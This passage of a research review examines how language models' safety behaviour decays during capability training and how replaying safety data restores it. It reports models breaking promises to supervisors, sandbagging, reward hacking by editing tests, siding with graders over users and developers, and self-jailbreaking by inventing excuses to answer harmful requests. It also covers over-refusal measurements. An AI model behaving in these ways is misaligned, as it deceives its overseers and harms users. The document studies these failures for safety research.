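A model can think about its grader without obeying it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether checkpoints from the same o3 run would follow the grader's preferences over those of users or developers. The study calls this tendency *reward-seeking*, which is broader than exploiting a flaw in one particular test.

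Telling the model in a prompt what the grader wants would not work well, because a capable model may suspect a trick. The team instead changed the model's beliefs by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, that treat a claim as fact. The measurement has three steps:

1. Train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader prefers one coding style and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
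2. Train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same coding tasks and compare how often they use each style. If the style follows the grader's preference, the model is siding with the grader.

The authorities need to conflict because, without a conflict, a well-meaning model might assume that users want whatever the grader rewards. Models made similar assumptions in early trials with only one authority, and it was unclear from the results whom they were trying to please.

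The team applied the method to four checkpoints, using three harmless features of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 sets of tasks, grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The results changed much less when the conflict was between users, leadership and a fictional European law, with no grader, which makes it unlikely that later checkpoints simply absorbed the documents better. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

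A further experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then complete a task that required it. This table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78, and a test about falsifying reports showed the same pattern. The model's honesty came to depend much more on what it expected to be rewarded. The run had not simply made it less honest, since the late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Before the document training, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task. The early checkpoint also broke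 promises more often before the document training than after it, perhaps because reading about honesty made both copies more honest.

To check the method, the team also applied it to two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they cheated by editing the tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 points before this training to 86 after it in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The smaller rise matches Redwood's earlier observation that Kimi K2.5 learned the cheating less thoroughly, which is some evidence that the method measures a real difference.

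The o3 results come from one run and mostly short tasks, but they raise a serious concern for experiments on decay. A model that refuses because it expects a grader to reward refusal can keep a perfect safety score throughout capability training, then behave differently when it thinks nobody is grading it.

### Capability training after anti-scheming training

An experiment with o4-mini is a closer test of decay. OpenAI and Apollo first trained the model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, by teaching it to reason from a written specification. They then gave it more capability training. Højmark published results from this experiment in a forum comment. The team had left them out of its final paper because it had not had time to validate them fully.

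In the test for deliberate underperformance, also called sandbagging, the model sandbagged in none of 600 samples before the extra capability training and in 14 (2.3%) afterwards. If the true rate had stayed the same, the chance that all 14 cases would come from the later model is about 1 in 16,000. But all the samples come from one test environment, so they can't show how widely the behaviour spread.

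None of the 14 responses cited the specification. In many of them, the model reasoned about what the test was for and concluded that it was supposed to do badly. Reasoning about the test's purpose and grading became 12.17 points more common in this environment. Across all environments, the increase was smaller but still statistically significant. The model may therefore have sandbagged to please an imagined grader rather than to avoid the consequences of a high score, which is the motive the test was meant to detect.

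OpenAI has also seen safety-trained models reason more about rewards after further capability training, though it hasn't studied this in depth. Neither result includes a matched run that kept the safety training, so it is unclear how much continued safety training would have prevented the change.

### Which changes look like drift

Passive drift should vary in direction across runs or models, while a change caused by selection should go in the same direction each time and shrink when researchers change the reward but keep the data.

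The small changes in Cho and colleagues' RLVR models look more like drift than selection, since some models improved and others got worse. All three instruction-tuned runs got worse, but a model that already refuses most harmful requests has more room to get worse than to improve. Weak selection is also possible, because a maths reward always favours answering over declining to answer. An experimenter could test this by adding problems with no solution and rewarding the model for declining to solve them. If refusals of harmful requests then held up better, the original reward had probably been selecting against refusal in general. The decline under Absolute-Zero was steadier, which suggests selection, but two models from the same family are too few to settle it.

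The search experiments provide the strongest evidence of selection. Unsafe searches appeared across two model families and two RL algorithms and increased alongside accuracy on the rewarded task, and changing the reward removed the loss of safety. Training selected for copying the question, and the models produced unsafe searches when they did the same with harmful requests.

Selection is also the most likely explanation for o3's growing attention to graders, because working out how a grader scores answers can raise the reward on almost any task. OpenAI has seen metagaming increase in more recent runs too. Nobody has published how large the reward advantage is, but researchers could estimate it from the training records by comparing, for the same prompt, the rewards of answers that discuss the grader with those of answers that don't.

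The sandbagging in o4-mini is probably a by-product of capability training, which rewards high scores and so would not directly favour doing badly on purpose. The training may have favoured reasoning about the grader, which led the model to the wrong conclusion in a few cases. More examples of refusing harmful requests would probably not fix this, because the problem is how the model interprets the task.

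## Why benign fine-tuning weakens safety behaviour

Benign fine-tuning is further training on harmless data, such as ordinary instructions, maths or code. Like RL without safety data, it gives the model no practice at handling harmful requests. Most studies of it use supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They show that refusals can disappear quickly and suggest several causes, only some of which apply to RL.

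### GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat for one epoch on two public sets of ordinary instructions, Alpaca and Dolly. They sent each model 330 harmful requests, 30 from each of 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of every answer from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share that scored 5.

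| Model | Fine-tuning data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset has its own system prompt, which the team used both before and after fine-tuning.

These Llama runs used Meta's recommended settings. A higher learning rate and smaller batches generally made the model more harmful, possibly because larger and less stable updates moved the weights further. Training for more epochs did not always increase harmfulness. Qi and colleagues suspect that overfitting made the models worse at answering harmful requests, so a harmfulness rate that falls late in training may reflect lost ability rather than recovered safety.

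Safety behaviour consistently weakened more for requests involving malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other categories, in both models and on every benign dataset. The original safety data may have covered these topics less well. An experimenter who tests only a few kinds of harmful request could easily miss those where safety behaviour decays first.

Qi and colleagues suggested that benign fine-tuning may weaken safety behaviour through catastrophic forgetting, or because helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, so that training for one weakens the other. Their experiment could not distinguish between these two explanations.

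### Newer models

Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions does not always weaken safety behaviour this much. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three newer models on 1,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. They then tested the models on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and scored the responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). The mean scores were 1.04 for Llama-3.2-3B, 1.13 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.00 for Qwen3-4B. In the 2023 study, Alpaca raised Llama 2's mean score from 1.05 to 1.79, on a similar scale but with different requests. The difference may be due to better safety training, cleaner data or the smaller number of examples.

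Other recent models have become much less safe after benign fine-tuning. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples, and its safety score from a reward model fell from about 5 to below 1. Kaplan's training on correct medical advice also made Llama 3.1 8B refuse much less, although training on Alpaca barely affected that model. The effect of benign fine-tuning therefore depends heavily on the data, and a good explanation has to account for that.

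### Shallow refusals and elasticity

One explanation, which *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* lists among earlier work, is that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A refusal usually opens with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", and once the model has written that, it will very likely finish the refusal. If it instead opens with the first step of a plan, it is likely to continue with the second. Safety training can therefore produce reliable refusals by changing little more than the opening, while barely changing what the model would write after a compliant opening.

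Benign fine-tuning can easily weaken a model's tendency to open with a refusal. If a model opens with a refusal 98% of the time, its log-odds of refusing are 3.9. Lowering the log-odds by 2 would reduce the refusal rate to 87%, and lowering them by 4 would reduce it to 47%. Ordinary instruction data could cause such a shift because nearly every answer in it opens by helping.

The search experiments by Yang and colleagues give some support to this explanation. Making an instruction-tuned Qwen model begin its response with a search weakened its refusals, even before any search training. But the model still refused fairly firmly, so its safety training must have affected more than the first few words.

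Another explanation is *elasticity*, a model's tendency to return quickly towards its pretrained behaviour when training resumes, because pretraining used far more data than safety training. Beam's pretraining used trillions of tokens, while safety examples were a tiny share of its much smaller SFT set. Safety training can also be undone quickly. In the 2023 study, five weight updates on ten harmful examples raised Llama 2's harmfulness rate from 0.3% to 50%. However, those examples pushed the model directly towards harm, so the result doesn't show that it would have returned to its pretrained behaviour without that push.

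If elasticity were the main cause, almost any further training should weaken safety. The three newer models hardly changed after training on Alpaca, which is evidence against a strong version of this claim. A return to pretrained behaviour would also leave some refusals in place, since some base models taught to follow instructions using only maths examples still often refused harmful requests.

### Benign examples that act like harmful ones

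A third explanation concerns the gradient, the direction in which a training example pushes the weights. Let $g_z$ be the gradient of the loss on a benign example $z$, and $g_h$ the gradient of the loss $L_h$ on a harmful answer $h$. After one small step of size $\eta$ on the benign example, the loss on the harmful answer is approximately

$$L_h(\theta-\eta g_z)\approx L_h(\theta)-\eta\, g_h\cdot g_z.$$

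A lower loss on a harmful answer means the model is more likely to write it. If the loss gradients for a benign example and the harmful answer point in similar directions, their dot product is positive, and training on the benign example makes the harmful answer more likely.

He, Xia and Henderson (2024) found that fine-tuning on 100 benign examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful ones raised the attack success rate above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. Many of the selected examples were lists or maths questions. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes this result, which suggests that a small part of a dataset can cause most of the loss of safety behaviour.

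*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* describes the same process over a whole training run. The team fine-tuned a copy of the starting model on harmful answers and called the resulting change in its weights the "danger direction". They got a "safety direction" in the same way, from another copy that they made safer with preference tuning. As Qwen3-8B trained on Dolly, its weights moved steadily in the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction.

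The weights changed quickly at first, while the safety score fell only from 5 to 4. Most of the safety loss came later, after the weights had started changing more slowly. If the same happens in RL, a flat safety curve early in a run is poor evidence about what will happen later.

The danger direction may not be specific to danger, though. The team used SFT to find it and preference tuning to find the safety direction, so the danger direction may include changes that any SFT would cause. *Safety Offset Learning* reports such an overlap in one set of weights in Llama-3.1-8B, where the updates from benign data and from one harmful dataset had a cosine similarity of 0.29 (0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction). Yet a similar run on benign data left the model's harm score at about 1. A fairer test would compare the danger direction with one from SFT on safe answers.

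### Removing the examples responsible

If particular examples cause the loss of safety behaviour, removing them should prevent it. Reddy and colleagues tested this on the SFT data for Tülu 3. They used a small Qwen model to compare the gradient of each example with the gradients of 43,469 unsafe answers, then removed the 20% of examples that most closely matched the unsafe answers. They trained four models on the remaining data, with three seeds each, and attacked them with GCG, a jailbreak that adds an optimised string of tokens to a harmful request. For comparison, they trained on the full dataset, on a version with a random 20% removed, and on a version from which a language model had removed the 20% that looked least safe. The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

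| Model | Full dataset | Random removal | Removal by a judge | Removal by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7 | 52.0 | 47.3 | 37.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3 | 48.0 | 46.3 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 7.0 |

The "up to 22%" improvement in the abstract is the relative fall for Qwen, from 47.7% to 37.0%. Success rates for a second attack, which spreads a harmful request over several turns, fell by 3 to 7 points. Scores on general knowledge, maths and code mostly changed little. The judge did much worse than the gradient method, which is good evidence that an example's content poorly predicts its effect on safety.

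Removing more data did not keep helping. For Llama 3.2 1B, removing 40% returned the success rate to 39.0%, about where it started. This may be because the method also discards safety data. Even at the 20% setting, it removed about 40% of the examples in two of Tülu 3's safety sets, WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix. These examples discuss harmful topics, so their gradients may resemble those of unsafe answers even when they teach the model to refuse. Surprisingly, safety improved anyway, and some of the gain may have come from changing the mix of refusals rather than from removing harmless-looking data.

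The method was more likely to remove simple coding tasks and maths solutions that contained a Python error, but Reddy and colleagues stress that these patterns are only correlations. It removed 8% to 19% of each of three maths sets, less than the overall rate, so maths as a whole was less suspect than the earlier experiment suggested.

The results compare fine-tuned models with each other and don't include the models' safety scores from before fine-tuning. They show that the choice of examples affects how safe a model ends up, but not how much of the difference is decay.

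### Requests that the model would have refused

*Safety Offset Learning* gives a simpler explanation of which benign examples weaken safety behaviour. Aligned models refuse some harmless requests. Training on helpful answers to these requests teaches the model to comply where it would have refused, and this may carry over to harmful requests.

In SFT, the push on the model's score for each token in a training answer is $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gave that token. If the model already gave the answer's opening token a probability of 0.98, the push is only 0.02. If it was more likely to refuse and gave that token a probability of 0.12, the push is 0.88. For most ordinary Alpaca requests, the model already gives the opening token a high probability, which may be why training on them changed the newer models so little.

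Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on four sets of 100 harmless requests, with the same helpful answers in each set. Before training, the model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests in the four sets. After training, its harm scores on AdvBench were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively. In the main experiment, which used 1,000 examples for each of three models, harmless data of this kind raised the scores to between 2.08 and 2.82, compared with 4.59 to 4.74 for openly harmful data.

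Initial refusals were not enough by themselves to weaken safety behaviour. The model at first refused 94% of the requests in one dataset and 91% in another, but it failed to refuse only 5% of harmful requests after training on the first, compared with 69% after training on the second. A superficial feature of the requests in the first dataset let the model learn a narrow exception and keep refusing other requests. Each result comes from one training run, but a 64-point gap is unlikely to be noise.

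This finding is another reason not to delete the harmful prompts from RL while keeping the harmless prompts that resemble them. A model that learns to answer harmless prompts it used to refuse may start answering harmful ones too.

### Reasoning models that talk themselves into complying

Models that reason before they answer can lose safety in a different way. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) gave the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT to nine open reasoning models trained on maths, code or similar tasks, and compared each with a model without the reasoning training. Attack success rates were below 5% for the comparison models and between 60% and 95% for the reasoning models, although the study counts even a vague but slightly useful answer as a success.

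Many of the harmful responses contained an invented excuse for complying. When asked how to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, one model wrote that this is a serious crime, then that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, and then gave a plan. Other excuses were that the question was hypothetical or meant for a story, or that the act was legal in some other country. Yong and Bach call this *self-jailbreaking* because the user never offers the excuse. They estimate that it occurs in 20% to 60% of successful attacks, depending on the model, so it explains only part of the loss of safety behaviour.

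The clearest case is s1.1-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on 1,000 science, maths and puzzle problems. Its attack success rate was 80.2%. None of the common excuses, such as "maybe the user", turned up in its training data, so the model did not copy them from there.

These models still recognised that the requests were harmful. In more than 85% of self-jailbreaking cases, the model described the request as harmful or illegal in its reasoning. When asked directly whether each request was safe, three of the models answered "unsafe" 95% to 99% of the time. This second test is limited because every request in it was harmful, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

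Yong and Bach also measured how the excuses affect s1.1-7B's internal activity, using one direction that tracks compliance and another that tracks how harmful a request seems to the model. Across 102 examples, a sentence with an excuse raised the compliance score by 3.1 and lowered perceived harmfulness by 2.9. When they made the model rewrite the sentence without an excuse, neither score changed much. When they artificially raised perceived harmfulness after the excuse, the model refused more often, so the drop seems to be part of why the model complies.

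The reasoning training evidently changed how the model applied its knowledge of what is harmful but did not erase that knowledge. This fits Reblitz-Richardson's finding that a model can stop refusing and still keep its moral judgement. Whether the model's values changed depends on whether a value is only a judgement about right and wrong, which survived, or also includes a disposition to act on that judgement, which became much weaker.

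The excuses can persist even when the model behaves safely. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B with 50 examples of safety reasoning added to its data, and the attack success rate was 4.9%. About 37% of the safe responses still contained an excuse. Refusal rates alone would not reveal these excuses, which could lead to unsafe responses again if later training made the model more compliant.

### Why RL tends to forget less

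Nearly all the damage described so far came from SFT. Cho and colleagues found far less damage from RLVR, though their RLVR models also learned much less maths. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) made a better-matched comparison and traced the difference to where the training answers came from.

In SFT, the model learns to write a given answer even if it was very unlikely to write that answer before. In RL, it learns only from answers it samples, which are far more often common ones than rare ones. Suppose a model answers maths problems in three styles. The table shows the push on each style's score from RL and from SFT on an answer that someone else wrote in style C. The RL push is the style's share of answers multiplied by the difference between its success rate and the average success rate (0.591).

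| Style | Share of answers | Success rate | Push from RL | Push from SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.5 | −0.064 | −0.70 |
| B | 29% | 0.8 | +0.061 | −0.29 |
| C | 1% | 0.9 | +0.003 | +0.99 |

RL mostly moves the model from style A to style B, both of which it already uses, whereas SFT moves it away from both towards a style it hardly ever uses. Learning an unfamiliar style takes larger changes to weights that other behaviour also depends on. The learning rate determines the overall size of the updates, so only the pattern within each column matters.

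Chen and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. A larger Llama model wrote the answers for the SFT runs. When Llama-3.1-8B trained on general knowledge, SFT improved that skill by 11.1 points but lowered the average score on other tasks by 38.5 points. GRPO improved the same skill by 14.6 points with no average loss on other tasks. Across the three skills and the two larger models, the average loss on other tasks was 5.6 to 38.5 points for SFT and at most 3.4 points for GRPO.

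The five other tasks included two safety tests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest, but the paper gives only the average over all five, which could hide a drop in safety. For example, GRPO training on general knowledge lowered Qwen-2.5-7B's average score by 0.2 points. The average would fall by the same amount if both safety scores fell by 5 points and the other three scores rose by 3. The study is therefore strong evidence that RL causes less forgetting in general, but only suggestive evidence about safety.

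How recently the model wrote its training answers mattered more than the KL penalty in explaining why RL forgot less than SFT. SFT on correct answers written by the starting model still caused heavy forgetting, with a loss of 34.6 points on other tasks in one run of Llama-3.2-1B. Most of the forgetting disappeared when the model wrote new answers at the start of each epoch. Answers written before training may no longer be typical of the model after several hundred updates. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. An older RL algorithm without GRPO's comparison to a group average also forgot much less than SFT.

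RL can also cause forgetting. In a simulation with simple probability distributions, RL preserved old behaviour when the new behaviour was close to something the policy already did, but began to lose the old behaviour as that distance grew. KL divergence from the starting model only roughly predicts the loss on other tasks, with a correlation of 0.52 across the smaller models' runs.

### What carries over to RL without safety data

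GRPO on maths problems should weaken the opening words of refusals less than SFT does. Suppose GRPO samples sixteen answers to a problem and they all begin with the same word. Their advantages add up to zero, so the updates to that word's probability cancel out, apart from any weighting by answer length. SFT on the same problem would raise the word's probability every time. GRPO is therefore much less likely to teach the model to begin every answer by helping, unless the model sometimes declines a problem and the reward favours answering over refusing.

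The gradient studies don't transfer directly to RL because they treat each example as having a fixed effect. In RL, a prompt's effect depends on which of the model's answers get higher rewards than the others. An experimenter could adapt the method by comparing the whole update from each prompt, including the advantages, with the gradients of harmful answers. This might identify, before a long run begins, which tasks weaken safety.

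Self-jailbreaking is more likely to carry over to RL. Reconsidering what a question means is often useful in maths, so RL may reward the habit. The model could then use it to find an innocent reading of a harmful request. Yong and Bach describe two of their nine models as trained only with RL, and both self-jailbroke, but neither result clearly shows that RL was the cause. NVIDIA's Nemotron model had first gone through SFT on another model's reasoning, which could have caused the self-jailbreaking. The other model, UniReason, is listed only as starting from Qwen3, which could mean either a pretrained or a chat model. If it started from a pretrained model, it may have had little safety training to lose. To avoid these problems, an experimenter should measure safety after any SFT on reasoning and before RL begins.

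The length of training is the biggest difference. The GRPO runs in *Retaining by Doing* generated at most about 130,000 answers, from 13,000 prompts with five answers each on two passes through the data. Beam's RL training generated more than 100 million. A loss of safety behaviour too small to detect in the shorter runs could become serious over several hundred times as many answers, especially if the reward favours it, as it did in the search experiments.

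## Restoring safety behaviour by replaying safety data

When safety behaviour decays without safety data, later training may have erased the underlying disposition from the weights, or it may only have suppressed it, so that it remains but no longer controls the model's answers. To tell these apart, researchers can add back a small amount of safety data and measure how quickly the behaviour returns. If a few hundred examples restore behaviour that originally took tens of thousands to train, later training probably only suppressed the disposition.

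Testing whether earlier safety training survived requires a control, because a few hundred safety examples might be enough to teach any capable model to refuse. The control starts from the same base model and gets the same capability training and the same few hundred examples, but it never had the earlier safety training. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that both models refuse 40% of harmful requests before seeing the examples. If the decayed model then refuses 95% and the control 60%, some of the earlier safety training survived. If both refuse 95%, the examples may have taught both models to refuse from scratch. The two models should start from equal scores, because the same training effect changes a refusal rate far more at 40% than at 2%.

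To test whether replay restores safety behaviour, researchers also have to reintroduce the safety data after the model has lost that behaviour. They often mix it in from the first step instead, which can prevent decay but can't show whether a lost behaviour would return.

### Replay during chemistry training

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent safety behaviour from decaying in models that had been introduced to their intended values at different points in training. The team wrote a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, harm and autonomy. A language model then wrote short first-person reflections based on it, which the team inserted into about 10% of the pretraining documents. Of five 3-billion-parameter models, two were trained on the reflections from the start of pretraining, one only in midtraining, and two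 not at all. All five then had the same SFT on 300,000 conversations, 10% of them with safety prompts.

In a multiple-choice test, the models that had seen reflections from the start more often chose the action that the constitution supports. They also took fewer risky options in moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, where introducing reflections at the start rather than in midtraining made a 19-point difference. Introducing them in midtraining was enough for resistance to jailbreaks.

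The team then trained every model on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching material, either alone or with 3,000 safety examples from the earlier SFT. With chemistry alone, the attack success rate on direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. With the safety examples, it stayed at about 2% for every model. Training on reflections from the start did not clearly help models keep refusing. Scores on the two tests of values also fell for every model after chemistry alone, but the models trained on reflections from the start still scored higher than the others. Replaying the safety examples prevented most of the drop in these scores.

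Some of the apparent loss of values came from the answer format. After the chemistry training, the models tended to begin with prose instead of one of the four letters the test required. One of the models with early reflections scored 40.1% on the constitution test with the original prompt. The same model scored about 56% when the team began its answer with a phrase that led naturally to a letter. The team used this method only for the chemistry-trained models, so it is uncertain how far their scores fell from the starting checkpoint. Runs with and without replay can still be compared fairly, because both used the same method.

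The experiment doesn't include the control for suppression, but another experiment in the same paper is similar to it. Minder and colleagues varied the share of safety prompts in SFT from 0% to 60%, starting each time from a model with no earlier safety post-training. Attack success dropped sharply once the data included safety examples, and fell only modestly further beyond 5%, or 15,000 examples. So a model can learn refusals quickly even when it has none to recover. An experimenter could run the missing control by taking a model whose SFT contained no safety prompts and training it on the chemistry data with the 3,000 safety examples. If its attack success also ended near 2%, the low rate after replay would not be evidence that the original refusals had survived.

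The value scores are harder to explain, because changing the safety share of SFT hardly affected them, yet replaying 3,000 safety examples prevented most of their fall during chemistry training. Perhaps the replayed answers, which apply the constitution in the first person, kept the model in its usual role as an assistant. Replaying 3,000 ordinary conversations from the same SFT set would test this explanation, since their answers are in the same style.

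### Why earlier safety training should speed up recovery

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give a mathematical reason to expect fast recovery. In the simplest case, the model answers a prompt with a single token. Let $S$ be the probability that the answer is safe. Let $a_i$ be the probability of token $i$ among the model's safe answers, $b_i$ its probability among the unsafe ones, and $p_i$ its share of the training answers. If training on one token doesn't directly affect the scores of the others, a small step of SFT with learning rate $\eta$ changes $S$ by

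$$\Delta S\approx\eta\,S(1-S)\Big[\underbrace{\sum_i p_i(a_i-b_i)}_{\text{driving force}}\;\underbrace{-\,S\sum_i a_i^2+(1-S)\sum_i b_i^2}_{\text{rebound force}}\Big].$$

The driving force is positive when the training answers resemble the model's safe answers more than its unsafe ones. The rebound force arises because SFT lowers the probability of whatever the model already tends to write. This force pulls a very safe model towards being less safe and a very unsafe model towards being safer.

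The rebound is stronger when the model's answers are less varied. If every safe answer is the same refusal, $\sum a_i^2=1$, and if the safe answers are split equally among ten refusals, the sum is 0.1. For a model that is safe 90% of the time and whose unsafe answers vary widely, the rebound force is about −0.9 with one refusal and −0.09 with ten.

The formula also predicts that two models with the same safety score can recover at different speeds. Suppose the safety data always uses the same refusal. A model that has trained on this data before might use that refusal in half of its remaining safe answers, while a model that has never seen the data might use it in 5%. When both models then train on this data, the driving force from the safe answers is 0.5 in the first model and 0.05 in the second. Huang and colleagues call this head start *rehearsal priming*.

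They tested the prediction on base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, after a short round of ordinary instruction tuning:

1. Train the model on safe answers to harmful requests, for between 128 and 1,024 steps.
2. Train it on unsafe answers until its safety rate is within half a percentage point of where it began.
3. Train it on safe answers again and measure how quickly the safety rate rises.

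Models recovered faster in the third stage when safety training in the first stage had lasted longer. However, safety collapsed quickly in the second stage regardless of how long the first had lasted. Each result is an average over three seeds.

The reversed models also kept a measurable trace of the first stage. In one series with Gemma, the average log-probability per token of the original safe answers was −1.376 before any safety training. After 1,024 steps of safety training and a full reversal, it was −1.041, so a typical token became about 40% more likely. This trace grew with the length of the first stage. Elasticity, the pull back towards pretrained behaviour, would not by itself explain that growth.

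This is good evidence of suppression, with two limits. First, the second stage trained the models on unsafe answers instead of just leaving out safety data. Second, the safe answers in the first and third stages came from the same model, Qwen3-8B, so the trace may partly be a memory of its phrasing. An experimenter could distinguish retained safety behaviour from remembered phrasing by restoring safety with new prompts and with refusals from a different source. The team found the same head start when they trained models to write positive or negative film reviews, which suggests that it is a general property of fine-tuning and tells us little about values in particular.

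Earlier training also makes misbehaviour easier to relearn. Models that had learned broad misbehaviour from bad advice, then lost it through training on good advice, quickly misbehaved again when retrained on bad advice.

Huang and colleagues separately tested the effect of variety in the safety data. They taught models to refuse using four datasets, which ranged from a single stock sentence to answers in ten different styles. Among models compared at the same safety rate, those trained on less varied refusals lost safety faster, even when the later training was on harmless Alpaca instructions. Varied safety data may therefore need less replay.

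### Replaying answers or matching the old model

Replay can train the model on a stored answer or train it to keep the probabilities it used to assign to that answer. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, separated the two methods in a factorial experiment. They fine-tuned instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on three tasks in a row: completing Python code, summarising German news and answering science questions. For each task, they added 500 replay examples to 5,000 task examples, so replay always made up 9% of the training data. Of the replay examples, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless but similar-looking request with a helpful answer.

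*Supervised replay* trained the model on those answers. *Distillation* instead penalised any change in the model's token scores on the same examples from their values before the first task. The table gives percentages averaged over three task orders. The over-refusal figures come from OR-Bench-Hard, a difficult test.

| Training | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: over-refusal | Llama: attack success | Llama: over-refusal |
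|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.1 | 13.0 | 5.8 | 72.4 |
| No replay | 69.6 | 3.9 | 38.3 | 11.1 |
| Supervised replay | 1.0 | 66.4 | 1.2 | 77.2 |
| Distillation | 46.7 | 18.1 | 4.9 | 74.9 |
| Both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 1.4 | 72.3 |

Distillation mostly kept each model as it was, including its faults. Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused three-quarters of the difficult harmless ones. Supervised replay made both models much safer than they were at the start, but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. On XSTest, an easier test, supervised replay raised Llama's over-refusal from 4.8% to 24.9%, while distillation left it at 4.5%. Scores on the three tasks were similar with every method, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the increase in over-refusal.

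Llama began with strong safety behaviour and Mistral with little, yet the same 500 examples brought both to an attack success rate of about 1%. A low rate after replay is therefore weak evidence that a model had retained its earlier training, so the suppression test needs a control.

The order of tasks also mattered. Without replay, attacks on Llama succeeded 10.4% of the time right after science questions when they were the first task, but an average of 47.7% of the time when they were the last. A developer who tests replay on one task at a time could underestimate how much replay a longer sequence needs.

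Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also measured how far fine-tuning moved the direction in each model's activity that separates harmful from harmless requests. This movement is a poor guide to whether safety has decayed. In Mistral, the cosine similarity between the directions before and after fine-tuning was 0.74 without replay and 0.72 with supervised replay, although the model without replay was the least safe and the one with supervised replay was the safest. Distillation preserved the direction almost perfectly (0.98) but left attack success at 46.7%.

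They then removed the direction from each fine-tuned model and counted how many refusals disappeared. In Llama, this eliminated 71% of refusals after distillation but only 6% after supervised replay. The refusals that supervised replay produced seem to depend on something else in the network, so a model can regain its old score through a different mechanism. This test used one layer and 60 prompts, and a different direction or layer might account for the remaining refusals.

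### A KL penalty on safety prompts

The usual KL penalty applies only to prompts in the RL mixture, so developers can add a second penalty on stored safety prompts. This works much like distillation and doesn't require a judge to score new answers.

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) compared this penalty with ordinary replay in *Selective Generalization*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers to try to stop the misbehaviour from spreading to other subjects. Mixing in these examples did not help, and slightly reduced alignment on general questions. Giving them much more weight helped, but the model then learned less of the medical task. A KL penalty on the same examples gave a better trade-off.

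The medical task here was to give bad advice, so losing some of that ability hardly matters in practice. A second experiment is closer to ordinary capability training. The team taught a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors, using conversations in which the user's proposed answer was always right. The model got better at maths but also began to agree with users who were wrong. To counter this, the team used examples in which the assistant corrects false claims about capital cities. The KL penalty again looked promising, though results varied widely across the six seeds.

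In both experiments, the models overfitted to the alignment data, learning to behave well on those examples but not in general. The team reproduced this in a toy task where the model had to name a colour given a word and a point. After retraining on words for positive emotions, it forgot the rule for every other category. Adding examples with one word from another category usually restored the right answer for that word and little else. A developer who tests a model on the same kinds of prompt used for replay could easily mistake this narrow recovery for a full one.

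The source of the replayed answers may explain part of the KL penalty's advantage. If the starting model $\pi_0$ wrote the answers, SFT on them pushes the score of token $i$ by $\pi_0(i)-\pi(i)$ on average, where $\pi$ is the current model. One common form of the KL penalty gives the same push. Both pushes are zero until the model starts to change. Answers from another source push the model towards that source's style from the first step, even if the model is already safe. Developers who are happy with the starting checkpoint should therefore replay its own answers or use the penalty. If the checkpoint has faults they want to fix, as Mistral did, they need better answers than it can write.

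### Making the original model harder to change

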